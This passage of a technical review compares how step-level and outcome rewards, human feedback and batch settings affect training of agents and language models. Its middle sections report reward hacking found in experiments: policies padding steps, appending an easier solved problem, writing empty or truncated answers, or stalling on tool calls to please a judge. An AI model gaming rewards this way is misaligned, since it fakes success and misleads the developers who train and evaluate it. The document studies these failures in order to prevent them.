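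In simulations, a teacher that gave a large reward at the goal and punished wrong turns taught every type of learner the full route. But the human trainers did not reduce their praise for intermediate steps when a learner exploited it, and in one experiment they gave more of it to the learners that planned ahead to maximize reward. Developers therefore can't rely on trainers to notice and remove a loop. Potential-based shaping would prevent such loops, but people don't instinctively give rewards that way.

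### Feedback relative to current behavior

If feedback is a message, it may also depend on what the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. Online participants, whose number the paper does not give, rated every move from −50 to +50. In the first two episodes they watched, the dog either walked through the green cells, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe path. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

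MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage is a good model of such feedback. Suppose that crossing the green cells is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest path 10. The detour is an improvement of 6 for a dog that used to cross the green cells, but a loss of 4 for one that used to take the shortest path. The table compares these illustrative values with the feedback on the first step of the detour.

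| Dog's earlier behavior | Advantage of the detour in the example | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green cells | +6 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest path | −4 | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise, which contradicts the assumption that an action has a fixed score. But their feedback only partly matched the advantage. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it at least as much as the dog that had become worse. They were probably also comparing the dog's behavior with what they wanted it to do.

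MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage in the policy-gradient update, so the policy does not change when the trainer gives no feedback. COACH does not add up future praise, so it does not favor a loop of actions just because the feedback around the loop has a positive total.

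One experiment compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained the robot with a game controller that could send feedback of −1, +1 or +4. COACH learned all five behaviors, including following a ball and moving back and forth between two objects, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors but tended to forget earlier lessons.

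In one case, praise made TAMER unlearn a behavior. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay when it saw a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but it moved forward after the trainer rewarded it once. Suppose TAMER's predicted reward was 10 for staying and 6 for moving. TAMER would treat the single +1 as a new measurement of the value of staying and lower its prediction from 10 toward 1. Once that prediction fell below 6, moving forward would have the higher predicted reward. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

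The only trainer in this comparison was an expert who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, and other people may give less suitable feedback. COACH is guaranteed to converge if the feedback matches the advantage, which approaches zero as the agent masters a step. But in Ho and colleagues' longer experiment, people still gave about +0.43 for correct intermediate steps after the dog had behaved perfectly for seven days. The people who praised any step onto the path would be a bigger problem, because COACH would directly reinforce the dog's wrong turns.

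COACH also cannot safely reuse old feedback, because a rating can become wrong even if the trainer's goal and the task never change. For example, praise for the detour is useful while the dog is still crossing the green cells, but misleading once it knows the shortest path. TAMER's reward model, by contrast, can keep supplying rewards after the trainer has left.

### Ratings that arrive late

People need time to react to an agent's actions, and MacGlashan and colleagues put the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot took 6 to 24 actions in that time. To account for the delay, TAMER divides each reward among the recent actions according to how likely each delay is. On the robot, it split the reward evenly among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so each of about 18 actions got roughly an eighteenth of the credit.

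COACH instead assigned the feedback to the action taken 0.198 seconds earlier, and used an eligibility trace to give older actions a share. For −1 and +1, the share halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, longer than it took to train any of the behaviors. The trainer could therefore reward the last moment with +1 and almost the whole session with +4. For example, after the robot had followed a ball to the cylinder, a single +4 reinforced the whole approach, and the robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

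Both methods assign credit imprecisely. If only one of 18 actions deserved the praise, most of the credit goes to the others. This does little harm when the robot does the same thing for half a second, but it makes the feedback less informative when the robot changes its action quickly. A fixed delay also assigns feedback from unusually slow trainers to the wrong actions, though the trace partly corrects for this.

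### Shifting standards and longer clips

A trainer's standards can also change during a session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analyzed ratings from 50 people who had watched agents learn three visual games. Each person gave continuous scores between −1 and +1 for five or ten minutes per game. The same person often scored similar behavior very differently, especially in the two longer games. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, although lapses of attention could produce a similar pattern.

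Their remedy is to compare scores only within a window of about five seconds. Ten scores give 45 pairs, and differences smaller than 5 percent of the scale count as ties. If someone scores two moments 0.2 and 0.5 early on, and later scores similar moments −0.4 and −0.1, both pairs give the same preference. A reward model trained on these pairs did better than one trained on the raw scores when the feedback was good. Combining the reward models from many people worked more reliably, and in the more complex tasks it outperformed a detailed reward designed by experts.

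This method discards direct comparisons between distant moments. It also leaves the overall level of reward undetermined, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how the scores compare. In a task that ends at a goal, that level can determine whether the agent gets more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal.

These studies do not show whether people should rate steps or whole episodes. Studies from 2025 or 2026 in which people rate the same behavior both ways are hard to find. Recent methods often use longer units for practical reasons. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for adjusting robot policies, treats labeling every action as too laborious and has people compare whole runs. It then assumes that each step of the preferred run is probably better than the matching step of the other, so a poor start can get credit if the run ends well. *Reinforcement Learning from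 Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) develops the theory of learning from one rating per episode on a scale with several categories. It argues that such ratings are easier for people to give than exact scores and carry more information than a thumbs up or down.

The best unit for feedback may lie between a step and an episode. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated video clips of simulated robots. The researchers limited some clips to 200 steps because 50 steps were too few to judge the behavior and much longer clips tend to make the reward harder to learn.

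## Experiments on language models: scoring steps or scoring the whole response

When researchers train language models on step scores, another model usually assigns them, because there are too many steps for people to score. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers over about 6,400 episodes, which averaged roughly 40 to 80 turns late in training. A turn is one message from the model, often with several tool calls. Even one score per turn would require several hundred thousand scores. A judge model can supply that many, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

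### Where step scores come from

The best-known human step labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that 800,000 of these labels covered only 12,000 math problems. Lightman and colleagues trained one judge on step labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of up to 1,860 finished solutions per problem. The judge trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78 percent of problems, and the judge trained on final answers did so for 72 percent. Because the model that wrote the solutions never changed, the result shows that step labels help a judge choose among finished solutions but gives no evidence about the stability of training.

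A general-purpose language model can also label steps, and repeating its judgment reduces the noise. Rahman and colleagues had a model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. The majority verdict matched their own labels on 89 percent of 788 steps, compared with 76 percent for a single check. They then trained a smaller judge on the majority labels.

Repeated completions give a different kind of score, the fraction of completions that end correctly. For example, a researcher stops a solution after the third step and has a model finish it eight times. If six of the endings are correct, the third step scores 0.75. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that this takes a lot of computing and does not measure whether the step is correct. A sound step can score low because the problem is hard, and if the model usually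 recovers from a wrong step, that step can score high.

Another method redistributes the final score across the steps. A model learns to predict the final result from partial answers, and the change in its prediction at each step becomes that step's reward. This requires final results but no step labels.

### Adding step scores to the outcome

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, combine the two kinds of reward in the simplest way:

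$$r_{\text{total}}=0.5\,r_{\text{outcome}}+0.5\times(\text{average step score})$$

Every word in the episode then gets the same advantage. The judge adds information to the score, but the policy still can't learn from the score which step was good.

Zhao and colleagues give each turn its own advantage:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here *r* is the judge's score for turn *t* of attempt *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at that turn across all attempts at the same task. The weight λ sets the strength of the process reward. Suppose that at turn 30, the model looks at a useful new frame in four of eight attempts and scores +1, while in the other four it writes an answer file and scores 0. The normalized scores are +0.94 and −0.94. With λ = 0.5, looking at the frame gets 0.47 more than it would from the outcome alone,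 and writing the file gets 0.47 less.

### The video-editing experiment

Zhao and colleagues used four types of task, each a stage in cutting a short stretch of a trailer. In Content Selection, the model picks the right shots from a pool of 21 to 36. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order. In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut, it leaves the pictures unchanged, chooses dialogue, music and transitions, and renders the result. They built 797 tasks from 49 films, trained on 716 of them and tested on the other 81, which came from six films kept out of training.

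All outcome scores run from 0 to 1. A program scores the first two types by comparing the answer with the released trailer. The Rough Cut score combines a program's measurements with judgments by the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Fine Cut score relies entirely on that model's judgments.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates. When they trained with rewards, each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each turn three times, and the average became the process score. A turn earned +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or real progress on the edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors or persistent repetition.

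One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout. Another started from that run's policy after update 20 and faded the process reward out by update 30:

$$\lambda=0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

where *u* is the number of the update. The weight falls quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. After update 30, only the outcome counts.

The table shows scores averaged over four attempts at each test task. The last column gives the share of attempts that reached the limit on turns or text before finishing.

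| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and fixed process reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and fading process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

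With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after about update 30, a clear case of reward hacking. The final policy made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under outcome reward alone. It looked at more images and reasoned longer, but often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns. Its Content Selection score barely exceeded the 0.478 that a policy would get by selecting every shot.

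The judge's rules could explain this. They score routine file operations 0, while another informative look at the film can earn +1. As in the turn-30 example, the process reward can discourage the policy from writing down its answer. The repetition penalty was too narrow to stop this because it applied only when the same command gave the same output three turns in a row. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

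Fading the process reward mostly avoided the problem. The policy still looked at far more images than with outcome reward alone, but it usually finished. Nearly all of its advantage over outcome reward alone came from Fine Cut, where it scored about 45 percent higher. It scored slightly higher on Narrative Sequencing and slightly lower on the other two types.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that outcome reward works less well on Fine Cut because good and bad turns are more mixed within each attempt. They had the process judge label every turn in one set of attempts by the untrained model and calculated

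$$\text{mixing}=\frac{2\min(n_+,n_-)}{n_++n_-}$$

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good and bad turns. An attempt with 10 good turns and 20 bad ones scores 0.67. The average was 0.65 for Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other types. An outcome reward pushes all the turns in an attempt in the same direction, so it makes more mistakes when they are mixed. This fits the results, but with only four types of task, other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

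The evidence for fading is also limited. Each schedule had only one training seed, so the overall difference between 0.413 and 0.447 could partly be luck. The jump in unfinished attempts from 0.3 to 44.1 percent is much harder to explain by luck. Zhao and colleagues chose the fading period after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and a developer starting a new run would not know when to begin fading. Both judges were Gemini models and may share biases that inflate the Fine Cut scores.

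### Word-level targets in the same experiment

Zhao and colleagues also tested on-policy self-distillation, a much denser signal that uses no reward. The policy attempts a task, and then a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the original model, receives the attempt along with information the policy did not have. Training moves the policy's probabilities toward the teacher's at every word.

The final score was 0.277 when the extra information was the reference answers, slightly below the untrained model's 0.284. It fell to 0.044 when the extra information was a suggested next action for each turn, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Fine Cut scored zero. The average reasoning per turn of the policy trained with these suggestions shrank from 644 characters to 59, and the policy never looked at an image in 35 percent of attempts.

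One proposed cause is the size of the updates. The suggestions caused about 15 times as much disagreement between the teacher and the policy as the reference answers did. The average gradient was 14 times as large, and on 22 of the 50 updates the gradient exceeded the limit above which the training program scales it down.

With the reference answers, the useful signal may instead have been too diluted. Training gave every word equal weight, and the 5 percent of turns with the most disagreement accounted for 47 percent of the total disagreement but only 18 percent of the words. But disagreement does not show that the teacher was right, and Zhao and colleagues present both causes as unproven.

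A simpler explanation for the loss of reasoning may be that the teacher, given the next action, could write it down without working it out, and so may have assigned higher probability to short reasoning. The policy would then learn to reason briefly without having the suggested action that made brief reasoning sufficient. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of density, because the self-distillation runs used one attempt per task instead of eight and never trained on success.

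### How policies exploit step scores

The other experiments mostly use math problems, where a step is a few lines of a written solution. Rahman and colleagues found three ways policies gained reward without solving more problems, and each resulted from the reward calculation.

In the first case, the judge read the whole response and gave a single verdict. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then append a different problem that it could solve. The judge approved the appended solution, so the reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The collapse took 50 to 100 updates with judges that checked each step. A judge trained only to give a final verdict lasted until about update 400 and then failed suddenly. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rejecting any response with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

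Another version of the reward weighted the verdict at 60 percent and the share of steps the judge marked correct at 40 percent. Under this reward, the policy learned to split simple arithmetic into more steps. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 at update 270.

GRPO can turn the small gain from this padding into a large advantage because it divides by the standard deviation within the group. An accepted solution with two faulty steps out of 19 earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 17/19 = 0.958, and adding 20 trivial correct steps raises this to 0.979. If the judge accepts every solution to a problem and half of them are padded this way, the padded ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The gap between right and wrong answers is the same size when half the answers are right.

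A third version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy then put its entire solution into one step, which earned the full reward of 1 instead of a small fraction for each of many steps.

Gadetsky and colleagues compared two judges that used the same training method, base model and set of solutions. One learned from human labels for each step. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model gives to a plus or minus sign after each step. When the judges picked the best of eight finished answers, their average accuracies on three math tests were 60.0 and 60.1 percent.

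Their behavior in training was very different. The table shows when hacking began, with step scores as the only reward.

| Policy | Judge trained on human labels | Judge trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before update 50 | None in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred updates | None in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Around update 30 | Around update 100 |

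With the judge trained on human labels, the policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, which still scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised judge, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening sentence and stopped. For example, it scored 0.99 for explaining that an absolute value gives two cases, though it never solved either.

The training method favors short answers because it bases the reward on roughly the lowest step score. If each step has a 5 percent chance of a bad score, a one-step answer has a 95 percent chance of avoiding one, compared with about 60 percent for a ten-step answer.

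To find out why the two judges failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third one by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised judge. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote a complete solution as a single long step. Because the experiment changed only the labels, this suggests that the kind of hacking depends more on the labels than on how the judge learns from them, although the experiment covered only one policy model.

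Checking some final answers against the true outcome did not reliably prevent reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues checked the final answer for 10 percent of the training data, but every policy trained with the human-labeled judge still hacked its reward. In one run with the 1.5B model, hacking began earlier with the check than without it. They did not try checking more of the answers or giving the check more weight.

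*PRPO* (Ding, Lv et al., 2026) offers an explanation for collapse under process reward alone. If the first ten words of an answer each have an advantage of −0.2 and the next has +1, the negative values add up to −2 and outweigh the +1, so the policy becomes less likely to produce that sequence. Over many updates, this could make the policy stop before it reaches the good part. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on process reward alone, its answers became shorter and finally turned into meaningless fragments.

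They acknowledge that their proof is incomplete. It also leaves out an important step, because making one opening less likely makes others more likely, and those don't necessarily lead to shorter answers. Gadetsky and colleagues' results suggest that in some cases the cause is more direct, and the judge gives short answers high scores.

Ding and colleagues also show that reporting only the best checkpoint can hide instability. They standardized the step scores using either a fixed average and spread or those of the latest batch. The best checkpoints from the two methods scored almost the same on a math test, at 64.4 and 64.0 percent. But when they used the latest batch's average and spread, accuracy suddenly fell to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the training data.

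### When outcome-only training stalled

Qiu and colleagues report the opposite pattern in agents that analyze data by writing and running code. An agent trained on outcome reward alone stopped improving after about 200 updates. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible words, had fallen to about 0.12. An agent with low entropy keeps trying nearly the same thing. When the researchers added process reward at equal weight, entropy stayed at about 0.18 and the reward kept rising.

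The agent trained with process reward also beat the agent trained on outcomes on two held-out tests of data analysis, scoring 78.7 percent on DABench and 64.8 percent on TableBench. It became more likely to solve a problem at least once in three tries, while the agent trained on outcomes did not. These results make reward hacking an unlikely explanation for the rising reward.

Qiu and colleagues designed their judge for this kind of work. It can run its own code to check a result, so it can catch a program that runs without an error message but gives the wrong answer. It also gives 0.5, instead of 0, for a mistake the agent can correct, such as guessing the wrong column name in a file. Existing judges often gave such steps very low scores, which would discourage an agent from trying things out.

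Qiu and colleagues conclude that finer rewards lead to more thorough exploration. But they averaged the step scores into one score for the whole episode, so no step received its own credit, and the benefit must have come from the episode score being more informative.

Ties probably explain part of it. Qiu and colleagues compared only four attempts at each problem. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, all four attempts have the same outcome in 41 percent of groups, and the agent learns nothing from outcome reward in those groups. Average step scores usually still differ, so training can continue. But breaking ties this way also allowed padding to increase the reward in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Breaking ties helps when the judge's small score differences reflect quality, but does harm when they reflect the number of steps.

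### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once. In the table, "share" is the nominal weight of the step scores in the reward or advantage.

| Experiment | What receives its own credit | Share of step scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed weight | Each turn | Half the outcome's weight | Hacking after about update 30 |
| Qiu and colleagues | The whole episode | 50 percent | Continued improvement |
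| Rahman and colleagues, share of correct steps | The whole response | 40 percent | More and more steps |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, human-labeled judge | Words, mainly in the lowest-scoring step | All, or all plus checks on 10 percent of the data | Empty answers |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, unsupervised judge | Words, mainly in the lowest-scoring step | The same | Stable for two of three policies |

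Episode length may explain where process reward helps, but it doesn't explain where hacking occurs, since hacking appeared in both short and long tasks. In the video experiment, process reward helped most on Fine Cut, where attempts averaged 65 turns under outcome reward, and helped little or not at all on the other types, which averaged 32 to 38. Yet Gadetsky and colleagues saw gains on math problems that take a single response. Training with their unsupervised judge gave the 1.5B model an average accuracy about 4 points higher than training on correct answers did.

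None of these papers includes an experiment with different episode lengths on the same task. Fine Cut also had the lowest initial score, the most mixed turns and no program to check the result, so any of these differences could account for its larger gain. Zhao and colleagues cite another paper from 2026 for the argument that outcome reward can be enough even for long tasks if the policy explores widely.

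There is better evidence that the choice of judge matters. Rahman and colleagues trained policies with three judges, each of which gave one verdict per response, so the rewards were equally dense. Training with the judge that wrote out its reasoning about every step led to an average accuracy of 41.1 percent on three math tests, compared with 34.0 percent for a judge that marked the steps without explanation and 33.5 percent for one that gave only a verdict. Training on the correct answers led to 38 percent. Two of the three tests have only 30 questions, so the 3-point lead over correct answers is weak evidence, but the 7-point gap between judges is more convincing. It suggests that checking each step can improve a reward even if the policy gets one score per response.

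But a judge's accuracy on finished answers does not show how well it will hold up during training. Gadetsky and colleagues' two judges were equally good at choosing answers, yet one failed within 50 updates on a policy that the other trained successfully. The process judge in the video experiment also had no obvious advantage on Fine Cut. It could not process audio, although most of the work there concerns sound.

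The nominal weight of the step scores explains little, since they made up half the reward in Qiu and colleagues' successful experiment. The order of the calculations may matter more. Suppose one attempt succeeds with an average step score of 0.8 and another fails with 0.7. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, the outcome contributes 0.5 to the difference in reward and the steps only 0.05. Zhao and colleagues standardize the two parts separately, so the step scores always keep half the outcome's weight, however little they differ. The steps therefore had much more influence in the video experiment whenever outcomes differed. None of these papers tested this explanation by using both formulas on the same task.

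The only change of weight that these experiments test directly is fading it from 0.5 to zero. They do not show whether a constant weight of 0.1 would have worked as well. Zhao and colleagues also did not try other starting times or periods, so it is unclear how much the result depends on stopping just before the hacking began.

### Segments and redistributed rewards

A segment covers several steps or sentences, so it gives the judge more context than a single step and gives the policy more detail than one final score. Ding and colleagues cut each answer at up to five points where the model was least certain of its next word, since these often mark the start of a new line of reasoning. They scored each segment with an existing math judge and added the outcome:

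$$A_t=\frac{r_{\text{segment}}-0.5}{0.289}+\left(r_{\text{outcome}}-\text{group average}\right)$$

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and half the group is correct, a segment with a score of 0.9 gets an advantage of about +2.4 in a correct answer and +0.4 in a wrong one. A good segment can therefore earn a little credit even in a wrong answer. A segment with a score of 0.2 gets about −0.04 in a correct answer and −2.0 in a wrong one.

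The position of the cuts turned out to be critical. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test after training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, four worked examples in the prompt | 49.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 61.2% |
| Segments cut at random | 2.4% |
| Segments of equal length | 29.8% |
| Segments cut where the model was uncertain | 64.4% |

Splitting answers in bad places worked far worse than not splitting them. The judge may have learned to score complete steps, which would make its scores unreliable for fragments that begin or end in the middle of one. Ding and colleagues instead suggest that a random segment mixes correct and incorrect reasoning, so any score for it rewards or punishes the wrong part. The first explanation is likelier, because a whole answer mixes them at least as much and outcome reward still reached 61.2 percent. Testing the judge's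 accuracy on each kind of segment would help settle this.

Another compromise uses the outcome to decide whether steps are rewarded or penalized, and uses the step scores only as a filter. In a method that Rahman and colleagues call selective advantage, the steps of an accepted solution get credit only if the judge marks them correct, and the steps of a rejected one get blame only if the judge marks them incorrect. A sound diagnosis in a failed support case would therefore not be penalized. This method averaged 44.0 percent on the three math tests, compared with 41.1 percent for the verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, solutions kept getting longer. As they did, the judge missed more errors and the filter stopped working.

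Redistributed rewards should be harder to inflate because, as with potential-based shaping, splitting a calculation into more steps adds nothing to the total, unless later processing reintroduces an incentive to change the response's length. Learning these rewards from final results alone is also consistent with the theorem that outcome data can be enough when coverage is good.

There is little evidence from training. Rahman and colleagues list an average of 43.6 percent on six math tests for PRIME, a method that learns step rewards from final outcomes, and 43.9 percent for their own training on correct answers. They took the PRIME figure from its original paper, which used a different training setup, so we can't tell from the near tie whether redistribution helped. The averages also don't measure how either method behaves over a longer run.

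## Experiments on language models: how many responses to average before each update

The experiments on step scores do not show how many responses a developer should average before updating the policy. Other researchers have varied this number, but their results are hard to compare because papers use "batch size" for several different quantities.

### Prompts, responses and inner updates

A prompt is the question or task that the model receives. If the model writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts, the developer collects 1,024 responses in one round. The training program can average all of them and update the policy once. It can also split them into smaller sets, called mini-batches, and update the policy after each one, and it can go through the whole collection more than once. The number of inner updates is

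$$\text{inner updates}=\frac{\text{responses collected}}{\text{responses per mini-batch}}\times\text{passes}$$

The same 1,024 responses can therefore produce one update or sixteen.

| Use of the 1,024 responses | Responses in each average | Inner updates | Lag at the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Four mini-batches, one pass | 256 | 4 | 3 |
| Sixteen mini-batches, one pass | 64 | 16 | 15 |
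| Four mini-batches, four passes | 256 | 16 | 15 |

Going from one update to sixteen in a single pass changes two things at once. Each average covers fewer responses, so it is noisier, and most of the updates use responses from an older version of the policy.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) uses "batch size" for the number of prompts per round. By default, each round has 256 prompts with eight responses each, for a total of 2,048 responses, and eight inner updates. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates batch size by multiplying the number of samples each processor handles at a time, the number of processors, and the number of portions whose gradients the program adds up before an update. Working in portions saves memory but does not change the schedule.

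In some methods, changing the pool size changes the reward as well as the noise. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence in each answer, then ranks the answers to all the prompts in a batch by that confidence. In a pool of six, the most confident answer receives 2.45 if correct and −2.45 if wrong, while the least confident receives 0.17 or −0.17. In a pool of 1,024, the highest possible reward is about 7.5. The method later rescales the rewards within each prompt, which offsets part of this difference.

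### A record of 74 training runs

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the largest record of how inner updates affect stability. They trained 4-billion-parameter language models on math problems with PPO, using a value function to predict success. In some runs a checker supplied the reward. In others they tried to do without one, for example by using the value function's own predictions as the reward.

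The retrospective analysis covered only the 74 logged runs that lasted at least 60 rounds. This excluded all three runs with 16 inner updates, which had stopped earlier. If those runs stopped because training was going badly, the remaining runs understate the failure rate.

Li and colleagues classified each run by its policy's entropy. They counted a run as collapsed if its entropy fell below 35 percent of its average over the first ten rounds, and as diverged if it rose above 180 percent of that average. Their later runs started at an entropy of about 0.32, which would put the thresholds at about 0.11 and 0.58. A collapsed policy keeps writing nearly the same response, while a diverging one chooses its words more and more at random.

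| Inner updates | Responses per round | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one | 256 to 1,024 | 29 | 23 |
| One | 1,024 | 25 | 0 |
| One | Other sizes | 20 | 8 |

Runs with several inner updates failed in both ways and at every batch size. The most common setup, eight updates from 256 responses, failed in 12 of 15 runs. The multi-update runs also had larger gradients, with a median size over the last ten rounds of 0.27 to 0.89, depending on the setup, compared with 0.10 for the single-update runs with 1,024 responses.

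Clipping has no effect on the first update from fresh responses, so Li and colleagues attribute the stability of the single-update runs to small steps, each averaged over many responses.

Eight updates from 256 responses leave only 32 responses in each average if the program makes one pass. Those runs therefore had much noisier averages than the runs with 1,024 responses, as well as more inner updates. The record does not show how much of the stability came from less noisy averages and how much from fewer inner updates.

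They also made more updates overall. A run with eight inner updates makes 480 updates in its first 60 rounds, while the longest of the main single-update runs made 378 in total. A run with more updates has more opportunity to fail, so comparing runs after equal numbers of updates would be fairer.

The reward also complicates the comparison. All eight single-update runs that failed collected 256 or 512 responses, but they used rewards that Li and colleagues later dropped. In three, the correct answers were withheld without an adequate replacement. Four used the value function's raw prediction as the reward, and one counted any prediction above 0.7 as correct without adjusting for response length. All seven single-update runs that used the checker were stable, including one that collected 512 responses per round for 500 rounds, so 512 responses can be enough when the reward is good.

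The runs also differed in their starting policy, maximum response length and clipping margin. Li and colleagues point out that the failures with several inner updates came from three different starting policies, and that all eight runs with several inner updates and the final clipping margin failed. The starting policy and the margin are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. But the final reward was used mostly in the group with one update and 1,024 responses, so it could account for some of that group's apparent stability. Even without this problem, 25 runs with no failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11 percent.

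A stable run in this record can still become less accurate. In several single-update runs, Li and colleagues used the value function's prediction, partly corrected for response length, as the reward. Accuracy on one math competition rose to 29.2 percent, above the 25.0 percent peak with the checker, and then declined as the policy exploited the remaining length bias, which pooling can't average out. The record counts these runs as stable because their entropy stayed within the limits.

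### Are inner updates or small averages to blame?

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares two setups whose averages were closer in size. The researchers first followed a widely used recipe that collects 512 prompts and updates the policy on 32 at a time. With 16 responses per prompt, this gave 8,192 responses, split into 16 inner updates that each averaged 512. The model's responses became shorter during training, and its scores on two math tests fell. When the researchers instead collected 64 prompts and used them all in one update, responses grew longer and the scores held steady.

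The stable setup averaged 1,024 responses per update, only twice as many as the unstable one. Doubling an average reduces its noise by about 30 percent, which seems too little to explain the difference. The 16 inner updates are more likely to be the cause. But this was a preliminary experiment on one small model, and Nohara and colleagues do not report repeating it.

Training systems often use one program to write responses quickly and another to calculate the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. In these experiments, this difference grew with the number of inner updates. With 16 inner updates it grew substantially, which probably added to the instability.

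One of Nohara and colleagues' main runs failed even though it also made a single update from 1,024 responses. The difference between the two programs suddenly increased before the failure. When they restarted the run with the same settings, it finished normally.

*TROLL* isolates the effect of inner updates better because it keeps the size of each average constant. Becker and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO and raised the number of prompts per round from 256 to 2,048. They kept the mini-batch at 32 prompts, or 256 responses, so the number of inner updates rose from 8 to 64. With ordinary clipping, the success rate during training got worse each time the number of prompts doubled. The larger batches therefore hurt because they meant more updates on older data. The experiment does not test what happens if all 2,048 prompts go into one average.

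Becker and colleagues then replaced clipping with their own method, TROLL, which stayed stable at every size. TROLL limits how far the probabilities at each position in a response may move from those of the policy that wrote it. If the KL divergence exceeds 0.05, the method replaces the new probabilities with the closest ones that meet the limit:

$$\pi \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\eta\log\pi_{\text{old}}+\log\pi_{\text{new}}}{\eta+1}\right)$$

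η sets how close the result stays to the old policy, and TROLL calculates it separately for each position. Suppose the old policy gave two words a probability of 50 percent each, and the inner updates have moved them to 80 and 20 percent. The divergence is then 0.19, so TROLL uses about 66 and 34 percent to calculate the next update. An extra term in the training objective pulls the model toward those values. Clipping would not lower the first word's probability, and updates on other responses could still raise it.

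Both versions made the same number of inner updates on equally old responses, so these results suggest that inner updates do harm mainly by letting the policy move too far. If so, a lower learning rate might also have helped, but Becker and colleagues did not vary it in this experiment. Experiments that vary lag and learning rate together test this more directly.

### More prompts or more responses to each?

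A developer who fixes the number of responses per update still has to choose how to divide them among prompts. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tried nine ways to divide 256 responses, ranging from one prompt with 256 responses to 256 prompts with one response each. They trained three small models on each of two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Across the six combinations of model and problem set, 32 prompts with eight responses each was the best division or close to it.

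GRPO learns nothing from ties, where all the responses to a prompt succeed or all fail. This helps explain why a middle value works well. The table shows how many prompts and responses contribute to an average update if the model succeeds 10 percent of the time on every prompt.

| Division of 256 responses | Prompts with mixed results | Responses that affect the update |
|---|---|---|
| 128 prompts × 2 | 23 | 46 |
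| 32 prompts × 8 | 18 | 146 |
| 8 prompts × 32 | 8 | 247 |
| 1 prompt × 256 | 1 | 256 |

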